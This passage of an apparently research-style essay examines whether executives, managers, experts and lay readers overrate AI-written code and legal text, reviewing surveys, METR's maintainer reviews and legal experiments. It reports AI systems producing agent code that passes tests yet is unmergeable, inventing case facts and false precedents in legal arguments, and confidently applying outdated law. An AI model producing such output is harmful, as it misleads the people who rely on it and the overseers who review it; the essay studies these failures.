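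A fairer comparison would hold the task fixed. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) partly does this. In it, 162 software practitioners estimated how long a task that normally takes one working day would take with AI. The most senior group was the most likely to say that AI cut the time by 75%, but also the most likely to report no improvement. Seniority here meant years of experience, though, so the most senior group may include people who don't manage anyone.

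Usage logs can show how much tasks differ by rank. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) infers rank from job titles, then compares ChatGPT use by seniority and the tasks that managers and non-managers use it for. Message counts measure use, not benefit, so the logs would have to be combined with a survey to show whether leaders still report larger savings than staff who use AI for the same tasks.

Access to AI tools also differs. In *85% of Enterprise Employees Aren't Using AI to Drive Business Value*, the press release for its January report, Section states that individual contributors are 48% less likely than top executives to have access to AI tools and 54% less likely to receive training. Someone who has no AI tool and reports that AI saves them no time is reporting accurately.

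An executive who announced an AI programme also has an incentive to believe that it works, while an employee who expects saved hours to lead to job cuts has an incentive to report none. In Section's January survey, 68% of individual contributors felt anxious about AI, compared with 26% of top executives. The anxiety has some basis, since the US executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 1.2% over three years. Part of the gap between ranks could therefore come from employees underreporting the time they save, but comparing the two groups' answers can't show how much.

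Even if leaders and frontline employees both report their time savings accurately, an hour saved may be worth a different amount to the company in each group. According to BCG, 58% of frontline employees do not put the time they save into more strategic work, compared with 36% of leaders. Frontline employees are also more likely to get little or no guidance on how to use that time.

### The case for asking managers

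METR recommends that AI companies tracking their own research speed survey managers or productivity researchers ahead of individual contributors. METR reasons that these people are closer to decisions about whether spending on AI tools pays off, so their answers about value may be more grounded and less biased. METR would also like to ask employers how much they would have to be paid to give up the tools, because most of the value of an employee's work goes to the employer.

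The researcher with the dashboard shows why a manager might estimate AI's benefit more accurately. She would honestly say she works 2.9x as fast, but a manager who notices that the team is producing about as much useful analysis as before will come closer to the true gain in value of 1.1x. A manager can also compare people who use AI a lot with people who hardly use it, whereas an individual can judge only from their own work.

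Yotzov and colleagues argue that senior executives have "the best line of sight" on how AI will affect their firms, and they checked how well executives had forecast sales and employment in the past. In one set of forecasts, a firm that expected its sales to grow ten percentage points faster than another's saw them grow about five points faster. However, executives can learn from their mistakes in forecasting sales because they eventually see the actual figures, while they never see how much of those sales they owe to AI.

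METR has not tested its recommendation, which is an informed guess. Managers may also have chosen the tools themselves, and many see only what their teams report. It's plausible that distance from the details makes them better than their staff at judging what a quarter's work is worth, but worse at spotting a fault in any single piece of it. If so, a survey that covers only overall benefit would not show that they miss more faults.

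### The missing study

These surveys can't show whether rank leads to overrating, because none of them had people of several ranks judge the same work and then compared their judgments with one reference measure.

A company could run such a study on a few hundred ordinary tasks. A coin flip would decide which tasks allow AI, as in METR's trial, and staff would log their time. Expert reviewers who don't know which tasks involved AI would check the finished work in detail and score its quality. The person who did each task, their manager and a senior executive would score it on the same scale and estimate how much time AI had saved. Nobody can observe the time saved on a single task, so the researchers would compare each rank's average estimate with the difference in average logged time between tasks that allowed AI and tasks that didn't.

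The study should also randomly assign half of the managers and executives to receive their usual summary and the other half to receive the full record of the work. If executives overrate the work only when they read summaries, the cause is the missing detail. If they overrate it just as much with the full record, the more likely causes are expertise and position. Adding managers from another department, who neither chose the tool nor answer for the results, would help separate those two causes. If the people who did the work rate it highest, companies have more reason to worry about those workers' judgment than about out-of-touch executives.

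## Do experts and novices judge AI-written code differently?

Surveys of executives and staff can't separate rank from skill, or from how much of the work each person sees. Experiments with code can separate these better, because researchers can establish in advance whether a piece of code is right, show it to people with different amounts of experience, and count their mistakes. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) did this with 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers.

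An assertion is a line of code that checks whether something that should be true at that point in a program is true, and raises an error if it isn't. The assertions in this experiment were postconditions, which check a function's output after it has run. Some researchers have proposed that developers review a few AI-written assertions instead of reading all the AI-written code. This only works if developers can tell good assertions from bad ones.

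### One function, two assertions

One function in the experiment, called `common`, takes two lists and returns the items they share, sorted and without duplicates. Given [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], it returns [2, 3]. The programmers saw the function, a description of what it should do, and one assertion about its output. They had to say whether the assertion was correct.

The correct assertion requires the output to be sorted, have no repeats, and contain only items that appear in both lists. The incorrect one collects every value from the first list that also appears in the second, sorts them, and requires the output to match. Its condition `ret.count(value) == 1` counts how often a value appears in `ret`, the function's output, rather than in the first list, so it doesn't remove duplicates even though it looks as if it does.

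For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right output is [1]. The value 1 appears once in that output, so both copies of it in the first list meet the condition. The assertion therefore requires [1, 1], and a correct function would fail it. Of the programmers who saw the correct assertion, 92% recognised it as correct, while 10% of those who saw the incorrect one recognised it as incorrect.

That was the widest gap among the 26 functions. The pattern reversed for another function, where 82% caught the incorrect assertion but only 18% accepted the correct one. So the programmers weren't simply approving whatever they saw.

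An assertion counts as correct here if it never raises an error when the output is right, even if it misses some wrong outputs. For example, a version of `common` that always returned an empty list would pass the correct assertion above. The programmers rated completeness separately, and their ratings correlated weakly (0.18) with an independent measure of how many bugs each assertion could catch.

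### Accuracy, confidence and comments

Each programmer judged ten items. Overall, programmers accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and 51.0% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. They took an average of 123 seconds to catch an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to accept one by mistake.

Kaufman and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may tend to accept what an AI gives them, or finding a fault may be harder than confirming that something looks right. The experiment had no human-written assertions for comparison, so we can't tell from it whether the problem is specific to AI.

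A follow-up study, in which ten other programmers thought aloud as they worked, fits the second explanation. The programmers judged an assertion incorrect 29 times. In 18 of those cases they worked through a counterexample, but in 14 of the 18 they already suspected a fault. If people look for a counterexample mainly after something seems wrong, they may never test an assertion that looks fine.

The main experiment also varied the comment, a plain-English explanation of the assertion. Each programmer saw some items with no comment and others with a comment that matched the assertion exactly, was too strict, left something out, or was wrong. For example, the incomplete comment for the correct `common` assertion explained that the output is sorted and its items appear in both lists, but not that the output has no repeats.

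Comments did not improve accuracy overall, even when they were exact. With incomplete comments, programmers were less accurate than with exact comments and more confident than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99). Their accuracy was 54.3% with incomplete comments and 62.7% with no comment, although Kaufman and colleagues treat that comparison as anecdotal. They report both lower accuracy and higher confidence only for incomplete comments, not for wrong or overly strict ones.

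An incomplete comment is a bit like a summary that omits a detail, so this result is relevant to whether distance leads to overrating. However, the programmers could still see the assertion itself. Accuracy also falls when people judge too harshly, not only when they judge too favourably, so a drop doesn't show that the programmers became more favourable.

Comments can affect whether programmers use AI code, as well as how accurately they judge it. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025), 173 programmers solved a problem alone and then saw an AI solution, with or without AI-written comments. Comments made programmers more likely to adopt the AI's code, regardless of their expertise. This doesn't necessarily mean they overrated the code, since adopting a good solution is sensible.

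GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both older models, wrote the assertions for Kaufman and colleagues' experiment. The researchers expect the results to hold for newer models because the experiment tests how people read code, not how well models write it. That seems plausible for code of this kind, although newer models may make different mistakes that are easier or harder to see. Newer models should also make fewer mistakes, and the share of faulty work affects whether reviewers overrate a batch.

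### The same reviewers can overrate one batch and underrate another

Let p be the share of assertions in a batch that are correct. If reviewers give yes-or-no verdicts and make mistakes at the rates in this experiment, they accept 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the others:

share accepted = 0.74p + 0.51(1 − p) = 0.51 + 0.23p

Overrating is the share accepted minus the share that is correct, or 0.51 − 0.77p. This is zero when p is 0.51 / 0.77, or about 66%. Reviewers overrate a batch with fewer correct assertions than that and underrate a batch with more. For a batch of 100 assertions:

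| Correct assertions in the batch | Correct ones accepted | Incorrect ones accepted | Total accepted | Overrating | Incorrect share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37.0 | 25.5 | 62.5 | +12.5 points | 41% |
| 66 | 48.8 | 17.3 | 66.2 | about 0 | 26% |
| 90 | 66.6 | 5.1 | 71.7 | −18.3 points | 7% |

Kaufman and colleagues showed people roughly equal numbers of correct and incorrect assertions. Measured against that even split, their programmers overrated the work by about 12 points. The programmers could see the function, its description and the assertion, so missing detail can't explain the overrating.

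In the batch with 90 correct assertions, the same reviewers would look harsh on average, but they would still accept half of the incorrect ones. Their review would reject 23 correct assertions and lower the share of incorrect ones only from 10% to 7%. A check for overrating alone would therefore miss how poorly these reviewers keep faults out.

The calculation assumes that reviewers' error rates stay the same as the work improves, but people who rarely find a fault may stop looking hard. Suppose reviewers of the 90%-correct batch start accepting 95% of the correct assertions and 80% of the incorrect ones. They would then accept 93.5 of the 100 assertions and overrate the batch by 3.5 points. So better AI work won't necessarily turn overrating into underrating.

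### Does experience make people stricter?

Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, Python skill, practice at writing assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy. Most of their programmers had between one and ten years of experience and none was older than 42, so the study provides little evidence about veteran programmers.

Two groups can also be equally accurate but overrate assertions by different amounts. A hypothetical stricter group might accept 64% of correct assertions and 41% of incorrect ones. If half the assertions in a batch were correct, this group would be 61.5% accurate, the same as a group with the rates from the experiment. But the stricter group would overrate the batch by only 2.5 points instead of 12.5.

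The ten programmers who thought aloud, nine of whom had more than five years of experience, got 39 of 50 judgments right, or 78%. Programmers in the main experiment were right about 56% of the time on the same assertions, with correct and incorrect ones weighted in the same proportions. Experience might account for some of the difference, but so might having to explain every judgment to a researcher and always having an exact comment to read.

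Less experienced people sometimes give AI work higher ratings. In *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* (2025), programmers rated language models' explanations of faults in beginners' code. Those with one year of experience gave higher ratings than those with three years on all five scales, including usefulness. The paper attributes this to the more experienced group noticing more limitations. But an explanation may be more useful to someone who knows less, so both groups could be right.

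First-year students also rated AI's output very highly. *Beyond Correctness* (Shakiba and Chaffey, 2026) draws on journals from 145 students on a software engineering course at the University of Sydney, covering 962 exchanges with AI. The students rated the output as perfect in 82.2% of the exchanges, with minor flaws in 17.3% and major errors in 0.5%.

This looks like overrating, but nobody checked the outputs independently, and many may have been fine. The course was mostly about requirements, design and prototypes, so few of the outputs were code in the usual sense. Students also had a reason not to report flaws, because the journal required them to describe what they had done about the problem if they chose any rating other than "perfect". Only 25 students used both "perfect" and "minor flaws", so most students' ratings hardly varied between outputs. The study had no experienced engineers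 for comparison.

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed more than 500 responses to a 2025 survey of researchers who write code. Each respondent described one task they had used AI for, then rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in doing the task alone, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their own ability to check the output. Programmers with less than about 3.7 years of experience tended to be more confident in the AI than in themselves, while those with more experience tended to be more confident in themselves.

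In this survey, confidence in the AI was almost exactly flat across experience levels (a correlation of −0.01). The crossover appears because confidence in oneself rises with experience (a correlation of 0.28), so it isn't evidence that people become more sceptical of AI as they gain experience. However, people described tasks they had chosen to give to AI, which leaves out the tasks where they trusted it too little to try.

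Experienced researchers didn't report checking differently either. Over half of all respondents mentioned running the code, but only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. People who described more kinds of checking weren't reliably more confident in their evaluation.

O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) report in *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* that less experienced programmers in the same survey felt AI had made them more productive. The best single predictor of feeling productive was how many lines of AI code a person usually accepted at once, though it explained only about a tenth of the variation. The survey didn't measure the quality of the code.

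*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who build software by describing what they want to an AI and running the result: 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professionals. The three groups gave similar answers about whether such code is fragile, hard to maintain, or only good enough for demos. All three tended to agree that it is useful for prototypes but often flawed.

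The groups handled the flaws differently. About 45% of professionals said they always checked AI code before using it, and the only people who said they never checked were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely to give up on debugging because they couldn't understand the code. So people can share a realistic view of AI code in general and still differ in how many faults they let through.

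That survey could have missed a small difference in opinion, because Fawzy and colleagues chose the sample size to detect a medium one. The experience groups were also unreliable. Of 96 people who classified themselves twice, about four weeks apart, 25 chose a different group the second time. The groups also had different code in mind, since professionals were about twice as likely as the others to use AI for production work.

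Few of these studies had people judge the same work, and only one compared their judgments with a reference measure:

| Study | Same work judged? | Reference measure? | Difference by experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and colleagues | Yes | Yes, known correctness | None found in accuracy |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | No, similarity to the AI's code | Comments affected adoption at all levels |
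| *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* | Apparently | No | Less experienced gave higher ratings |
| Shakiba and Chaffey | No, each student's own | No | No experienced group |
| O'Brien and colleagues, on single tasks | No, each researcher's own | No | Self-confidence rose, confidence in AI did not |
| Fawzy and colleagues | No, general opinions | No | None found in perceived quality |

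The only study that could have shown novices overrating AI code more than experts found no effect of experience on accuracy. I wouldn't be surprised if a study with more experts and larger programs found one, because a project's maintainers know things about its code that a newcomer can't learn from a few lines of Python.

### What reviewers find in code that passes its tests

Two METR studies compare detailed review with automated tests on the same agent-written code. In one, *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the open-source projects in METR's developer trial. Human developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The agent's code passed the project's tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points.

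METR staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions in detail, including four that had passed the tests. None of the 15 was ready to merge. The four that had passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, three had formatting problems, two had other problems with code quality, and one had a fault in its core function. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of them, about a third of the time the original work took.

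Four submissions is a tiny sample, and the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers. They also knew that an agent had written the code. METR's later study, in which maintainers would have turned down about half of the test-passing pull requests, fixed most of these problems. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed five models' attempts at 95 issues. They weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each change.

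The agents' attempts passed the tests 34.9 percentage points more often than the maintainers would have merged them. METR then divided the maintainers' merge rate by 68%, their approval rate for 47 human-written changes, which reduced the gap to 24.2 points. The two gaps imply that roughly 58% of the attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged roughly 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

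The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes varied by model. GPT-5's code had more quality problems than the Anthropic models' code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but it also produced more changes that passed the tests and still failed at their core function.

Some of the gap comes from the maintainers' higher standard. But the unadjusted gap was still 23.8 points when METR used a looser standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. So the maintainers weren't just rejecting good code over finishing touches.

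An overseer who takes a passed test to mean "ready to merge" would therefore have overrated these agents by a wide margin. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing less, because it compares maintainers with a test suite, not with other maintainers who saw less. METR would have needed some maintainers to judge the same changes from only the test results and a short description. Those maintainers might have been cautious, because they know from experience how much tests miss.

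METR's design may also have made the agents look worse than they would in normal use. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after review. But METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed automated tests and asked them to ignore any missing tests, which probably made them more lenient.

### Newer benchmarks and real merge decisions

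The newest model in METR's maintainer study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, and current agents are much stronger. Newer benchmarks have also changed what a passing result means. The best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited the benchmark in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

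The faults in those tasks can push scores up or down, because some tests are strict enough to reject sound work and others are weak enough to accept incomplete work. Experienced engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while OpenAI's AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%. Readers can't tell from the headline score whether the tests were too strict or too weak.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, describes attempts to fix this. For DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, people wrote the checks by hand, and an independent judge disputed the checks' verdicts in 1.4% of runs, compared with 32.4% for SWE-Bench Pro. Another benchmark, FrontierCode, scores code quality as well as function. Better tests should make it more likely that code that passes also works, but they can't ensure that it is good in other ways. On a recent security benchmark that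 the review cites, the best of six frontier agents wrote code that was both functional and secure on only 25.1% of tasks.

Merge decisions in real projects are more favourable than METR's reviews. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), projects merged 73.5% of agents' changes that reorganised existing code, including many that triggered new warnings from automatic code checkers. Many of those changes also removed other warnings, so merging them wasn't necessarily a mistake.

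Reviewers may also treat work differently when they know an AI wrote it. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examines changes to the files that set up servers and networks. Projects merged 87.4% of agent changes when the contributor hadn't disclosed the agent and 76.3% when they had. Compared with human changes in the same project, the merge rate was 4.0 percentage points lower without disclosure and 10.4 points lower with it. Reviewers may be underrating work labelled as AI. But nobody assigned the labels at random, so the disclosed changes may have been worse.

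Merge rates are a poor reference measure of code quality. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites one study in which 61.4% of agent pull requests had no record of human review, so many merges may not reflect a close reading of the code. It cites another in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests showed a clear failure by the agent, so many rejections have little to do with the code's quality.

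The tests that come with a change may be uninformative. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looks at agents' attempts to make programs faster. Only one in nine included a performance test. In most of the merged fixes that added tests, those tests also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them was almost no evidence that the program had become faster. Projects were no more likely to merge a fix if it included a test.

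## Do lawyers and lay readers judge AI-written legal text differently?

In blind comparisons of short legal answers, lay readers and law professors both tended to prefer AI's answers to those written by lawyers or professors. Lawyers have found serious faults in longer AI-written legal work, but nobody seems to have asked lay readers to rate that work. The harsher verdicts could therefore come from the lawyers' expertise or from the harder tasks.

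### Lay readers and advice from an unknown source

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 288 people in total. The researchers prepared 18 questions about UK traffic, planning and property law, inspired by real posts on a legal advice forum. For each question, they collected one answer from ChatGPT and one from a specialist lawyer. In two of the experiments, participants read nine ChatGPT answers and nine lawyer answers, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

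When participants didn't know who had written the advice, they rated the AI's answers 7.23 on average and the lawyers' 6.74. A repeat with 78 new people found a smaller gap, 7.08 against 6.82. In the third experiment, 110 people guessed the source of each answer. Given one answer of each kind, they would correctly pick the lawyer's about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The people who preferred the AI's advice may therefore have had a faint idea of where it came from.

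The AI's answers were also shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words to their 170, but harder to read. They scored 72 on Lix, a measure of reading difficulty based on sentence length and long words, while the lawyers' scored 57. A score of 60 counts as very difficult. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. The researchers left the styles unmatched because changing them would have made the advice less realistic, so the experiments can't separate the effects of wording and content. Only one lawyer wrote the answers in each field, so the results may also partly reflect how three people write.

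Preferring the AI's advice is a mistake only if the advice was worse. Schneiders and colleagues didn't evaluate its accuracy, so their results can't show that lay readers overrated it.

One of their examples shows why accuracy matters. Someone building a fence said the council had refused permission for a metal one and insisted on plain timber. The AI advised complying with the council to avoid possible fines. The lawyer replied that, unless the property is listed or in a protected area, a fence needs no planning permission if it meets certain requirements, which limit its height but not its material or colour. If the lawyer is right, a person who followed the AI's advice might give up a fence they were entitled to build. The AI never raised the question of whether they needed permission, so its answer would not alert them to this. But this is one pair out of 18, and the AI may have done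 better on others.

### Law professors and short answers

The strongest expert evidence also favours AI. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, recruited sixteen US professors who teach contract law. The professors submitted questions like those first-year students ask in office hours, and each answered ten that they had not written. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM answered the same questions, and NotebookLM could consult the course textbook.

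The professors then made 2,918 blind comparisons, either between a professor's answer and an AI's or between two AI answers, and each time chose the answer they would rather give a student. AI answers won 75.33% of the comparisons with professors' answers. The professors flagged 3.53% of AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.06% of professors' answers.

All sixteen judges preferred the AI answers more often than not. Professors whose own answers did well were no more likely than the others to favour a colleague's answer over the AI's. Similarly, in the experiment on AI-written assertions, more experienced programmers were no more accurate.

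However, Salinas and colleagues asked the professors to spend no more than about three minutes writing each answer and to do no research, so the human answers were not the professors' best work. A few professors' answers may also account for much of the 12% average harm rate, because individual rates ranged from 1% to almost 40%.

Style may have helped the AI here too. Longer answers and harder-to-read answers won more often. Lay readers in Schneiders and colleagues' study also preferred the harder texts, but those texts were shorter. Salinas and colleagues predicted the AI's win rate from length, readability and other features of the wording, and the AI won more often than predicted. This suggests the professors also preferred its content, although the prediction can't account for everything about style.

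A typical answer was about 90 words long, and a contracts professor can check all of it against doctrine they teach every year. These judges therefore had both the expertise and a full view of the work. Their verdict is good evidence that the AI could explain basic contract law and apply it to a short set of facts. It doesn't show whether the AI could find the important facts in a long case file, notice that a client had left something out, or build an argument over several pages. The judges also had no answer key, and they were asked which answer they would give a student, which is not quite the same as asking which answer is correct.

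Other comparisons have also favoured AI. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), a human expert's advice on a consumer complaint scored lower than every AI model's. Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025) reports that AI tools scored 74% to 78% on legal research questions, while lawyers scored 69%. A lay reader who prefers an AI's short answer may simply be agreeing with the experts.

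### When the client leaves something out

Real clients don't ask questions as well as law professors do. *LexPilot* (2026) had 16 undergraduates each read about real court cases for two minutes at a time, then write requests for legal advice from memory. The eight law students included 86.6% of the key details, and the other eight included 68.1%. The samples are tiny, but it makes sense that people without legal training don't know which facts matter.

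Chatbots often don't ask for missing facts that a good lawyer would request. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) had four attorneys each review ten chatbot conversations in their own field: immigration, foreclosure or personal injury. The attorneys found incomplete, misleading and sometimes dangerous advice. In immigration cases, chatbots that had too little information about the user's situation suggested steps that could make a migrant more visible to officials seeking to deport them. The attorneys pointed to the failure to ask for essential facts, which gets less attention than invented citations, partly because courts have penalised people for filing invented citations.

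Lay readers are badly placed to notice when a chatbot's legal answer misses a relevant fact. Someone who leaves out a fact because they don't know it matters will get an answer that fits everything they wrote. More detail about how the chatbot produced the answer wouldn't help either, since it wouldn't include the missing fact.

The attorneys had advantages over an ordinary user because they had read the court case behind each conversation and saw the researchers' labels next to the text. They also knew that a chatbot had written the text, and they had no lawyer's advice to compare it with. Their reviews are good evidence that the faults exist, but not that chatbots give worse advice than the help people could otherwise afford.

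### How experts mark longer work

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) tested three AI models on the exam's essay questions, which require candidates to read a long story, identify the legal issues and argue each one. The models produced 189 answers to 21 questions, and seven experts from a law faculty marked them. The average score was 25.6 out of 100. Real candidates fail automatically if they score below 25. About 5% of the answers were good and none were excellent.

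The models were GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus, which are all old now, so these marks don't measure current AI. Only one expert marked each subject, and none of the answers came from human candidates.

The experts' comments are more informative than the marks. When the models saw only the question, experts complained about the format of 28% of the answers they commented on, citing problems such as fragmentary bullet points. When the prompt also included sample answers, this fell to 6%. Complaints about weak application of the law to the facts fell only from 36% to 31%. The samples made the answers look more like proper legal essays without improving the reasoning much. A lay reader would probably notice the better format but not that the reasoning had barely improved.

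Checking the citations wouldn't have been enough to judge the essays. A law school graduate checked every law and precedent the essays cited and found that 15% of the references to laws and 67% of those to precedents were false. The experts gave the model o3 much higher marks than GPT-4o, around 30 against 17, even though o3 had a higher rate of false references.

### A persuasive argument with invented facts

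*LEGALSCOPE* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models, including several from 2026, on tasks drawn from 56 Chinese court judgments. In each task, the model received a set of facts and had to argue for or against the court's handling of one issue without adding facts of its own. An AI judge scored every answer from 0 to 4 on whether the cited law was relevant, whether the answer kept to the facts and instructions, and whether the argument was valid.

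The weak answers cited plausible rules in fluent prose and usually used legal vocabulary, but they relied on a rule that was too broad, left out a condition or added facts.

In one case, a patient who had sued over medical treatment called the existing expert appraisal unfair and asked for another. The court refused, and the model had to defend that refusal. Under Chinese rules of evidence, being unhappy with the result isn't enough to get a new appraisal, which requires grounds such as a serious breach of procedure or a clear lack of basis for the first one.

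Qwen3 235B, a Chinese model, wrote that a qualified institution had carried out the appraisal and reviewed all the outpatient and emergency records, including the electrocardiograms. It said the institution had analysed the treatment, the risk warnings and the cause of the harm item by item, "with complete procedures and sufficient basis". The case materials contained none of these details. The answer scored 4 for its citations, 1 for keeping to the facts and instructions, and 3 for its argument, an average of 67 out of 100.

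A lay reader would see a relevant rule, the conclusion the court reached and a list of facts connecting them. The facts the model invented are the ones the argument most needs. The rule depends on whether the first appraisal followed proper procedure and had a sound basis, and the model just asserted that it did.

A lawyer who saw only the answer might miss this as well. But a lay reader who had the case materials could catch it by checking each fact, without knowing any Chinese law. For this fault, level of view matters more than expertise. Other faults are different. Han and colleagues list five common types, and although they didn't test who notices which, it's possible to make a reasonable guess:

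| Fault | Example | What a reader probably needs to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or outdated law | General contract law cited for a point it doesn't support | Knowledge of the law |
| Missing condition | Damages discussed without properly dealing with causation | Knowledge of what the rule requires |
| Added facts | Details of an appraisal that aren't in the record | The case materials |
| Changing sides | An argument against the court that drifts away from opposing it | The instructions and a careful reading |
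| Jump to a conclusion | General rules on damages followed by a result, with too little about the facts | Practice at following legal arguments |

Outdated law may be the hardest of these errors for a lay reader to spot, because the text can accurately describe a rule that no longer applies. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three AI systems on 60 cases involving Indian contract law, parts of which had changed. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of at least 9 out of 10 in 31.7% of cases, compared with 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. Meta AI often made these errors because it applied the old rules. In such cases, a reader who relied on the AI's stated confidence would have been misled.

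### What changes when readers know the source

The lay readers in Schneiders and colleagues' study and the law professors judged text without knowing its source. Overseers usually know they are looking at AI work, and knowing this can change their ratings even if the text and their distance from the details stay the same.

Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024), in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, tested this with 33 lawyers and 42 law students. Each participant read two one-page documents in which a tenant acknowledges a debt. People had written both documents, but one carried the label "AI-generated" and the other "human-crafted". Half the participants, roughly, saw the labels the other way round. These are the average scores out of 5:

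| | Labelled human | Labelled AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, lawyers | 4.55 | 4.24 | 0.31 |
| Correctness, students | 4.81 | 4.19 | 0.62 |
| Language, lawyers | 4.33 | 3.88 | 0.45 |
| Language, students | 4.71 | 4.05 | 0.66 |

Participants rated the same documents lower when they believed AI had written them. The AI label seems to have affected lawyers less than students, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Code reviewers may do something similar, since open-source projects merged fewer changes made with AI agents when contributors disclosed using them.

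Participants might still have accepted the documents they scored lower. They complained about things like wording, structure and missing detail, but their comments on whether a document met the legal requirements were always positive, whichever label it carried. However, a debt acknowledgement is a simple document, and a label might influence readers more when they are unsure whether the work is legally sound.

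Schneiders and colleagues also told some lay readers who had written each answer. Among these readers, the AI's lead almost disappeared, with ratings of 7.42 for its advice and 7.30 for the lawyers'. They rated the lawyers' advice 0.56 points higher than readers who weren't told, and the AI's 0.19 points higher. They may have felt that they ought to trust a lawyer. However, the evidence that the labels changed the size of the gap was weak, and the two groups were different people.

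Anyone comparing close and distant overseers therefore needs to tell both groups the same thing about the text's source. If managers read a summary labelled as AI work while lawyers read the full document without a label, the label could lower the managers' ratings and hide any tendency to overrate work seen from a distance.

Knowing the source can also distract readers from the content. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) studied how Reddit users check AI-generated legal advice. In technology communities, users often questioned whether a post was authentic, for example because they suspected it was AI-generated or promotional. The paper suggests that this may distract them from whether the advice is legally accurate.

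### Has anyone asked both groups about the same AI text?

There doesn't appear to be any published study in which lawyers and lay readers rated the same AI-written legal texts on the same scale. A few studies come close:

- *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) describes an experiment in which lay people and legal professionals answered identical questions about contracts with hidden fees. The professionals were more sceptical that people had consented and that the contracts were enforceable. This shows that the two groups can read the same situation differently, but AI hadn't written the contracts.
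- In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), experts graded AI's answers to questions about abuse that involves technology, and other participants said how confident they felt about following the advice. Most felt at least somewhat confident. But quality and confidence are different scales, and participants often disagreed with each other.
- *What Users Cannot See* (2026) has a more suitable design. It checks whether 94 ordinary adults could identify features of AI responses that two experts had confirmed were there, but the responses offered emotional support, not legal advice.

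Without such a study, the lay and expert results in law are hard to compare. Schneiders and colleagues asked lay people whether they would act on advice about UK law, while Salinas and colleagues asked professors which explanation of US contract law they would give a student. The studies also used different AI models and compared them with different human writers. We can say only that both groups preferred short AI answers to human ones, so there's no sign that lay readers are unusually easy to impress. For longer work, there are no lay ratings to compare with the lawyers' criticisms.

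*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) compares the marks that an examining committee and GPT-4o gave to the same AI-written papers from the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4o gave higher marks than the committee, even though it had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. The two roughly agreed about style and language but disagreed about legal substance, where GPT-4o overlooked many of the weaknesses that the committee had found. GPT-4o saw each whole exam paper, so missing detail didn't cause this overrating.

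AI judges don't always overrate legal work, and their scores can depend heavily on the marking instructions. Han and colleagues tested three sets of instructions on 200 answers, which a lawyer had scored at an average of 75.5 out of 100. The AI judge's average was 76.8 with a simple checklist, 71.3 with the final version of the instructions, and 56.3 with strict instructions, nearly 20 points below the lawyer's.

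The AI judge got the average right but was unreliable on individual answers. When two lawyers independently marked 280 answers, the AI judge's scores correlated with theirs at only 0.31, compared with 0.91 for exam questions that had a reference answer. It gave GPT-5.4 Mini 15 points more than the lawyers did and Gemini 3 Flash about 12 points less. The judge was a version of GPT-5.5, and Han and colleagues can't rule out that it favoured a familiar style.

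Researchers could compare lawyers and lay readers quite cheaply by reusing the 36 public answers from Schneiders and colleagues. Solicitors could rate the answers on the same nine-point scale without knowing the source, while other specialists checked them in detail for errors. If the AI's advice was no worse than the lawyers', the lay readers' preference for it would be reasonable. If it was worse and the solicitors rated it lower, that would be good evidence that lay readers overrate AI's legal advice because they lack the expertise to see its flaws.

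## What happens when the same work is judged as a plan and then as a result?

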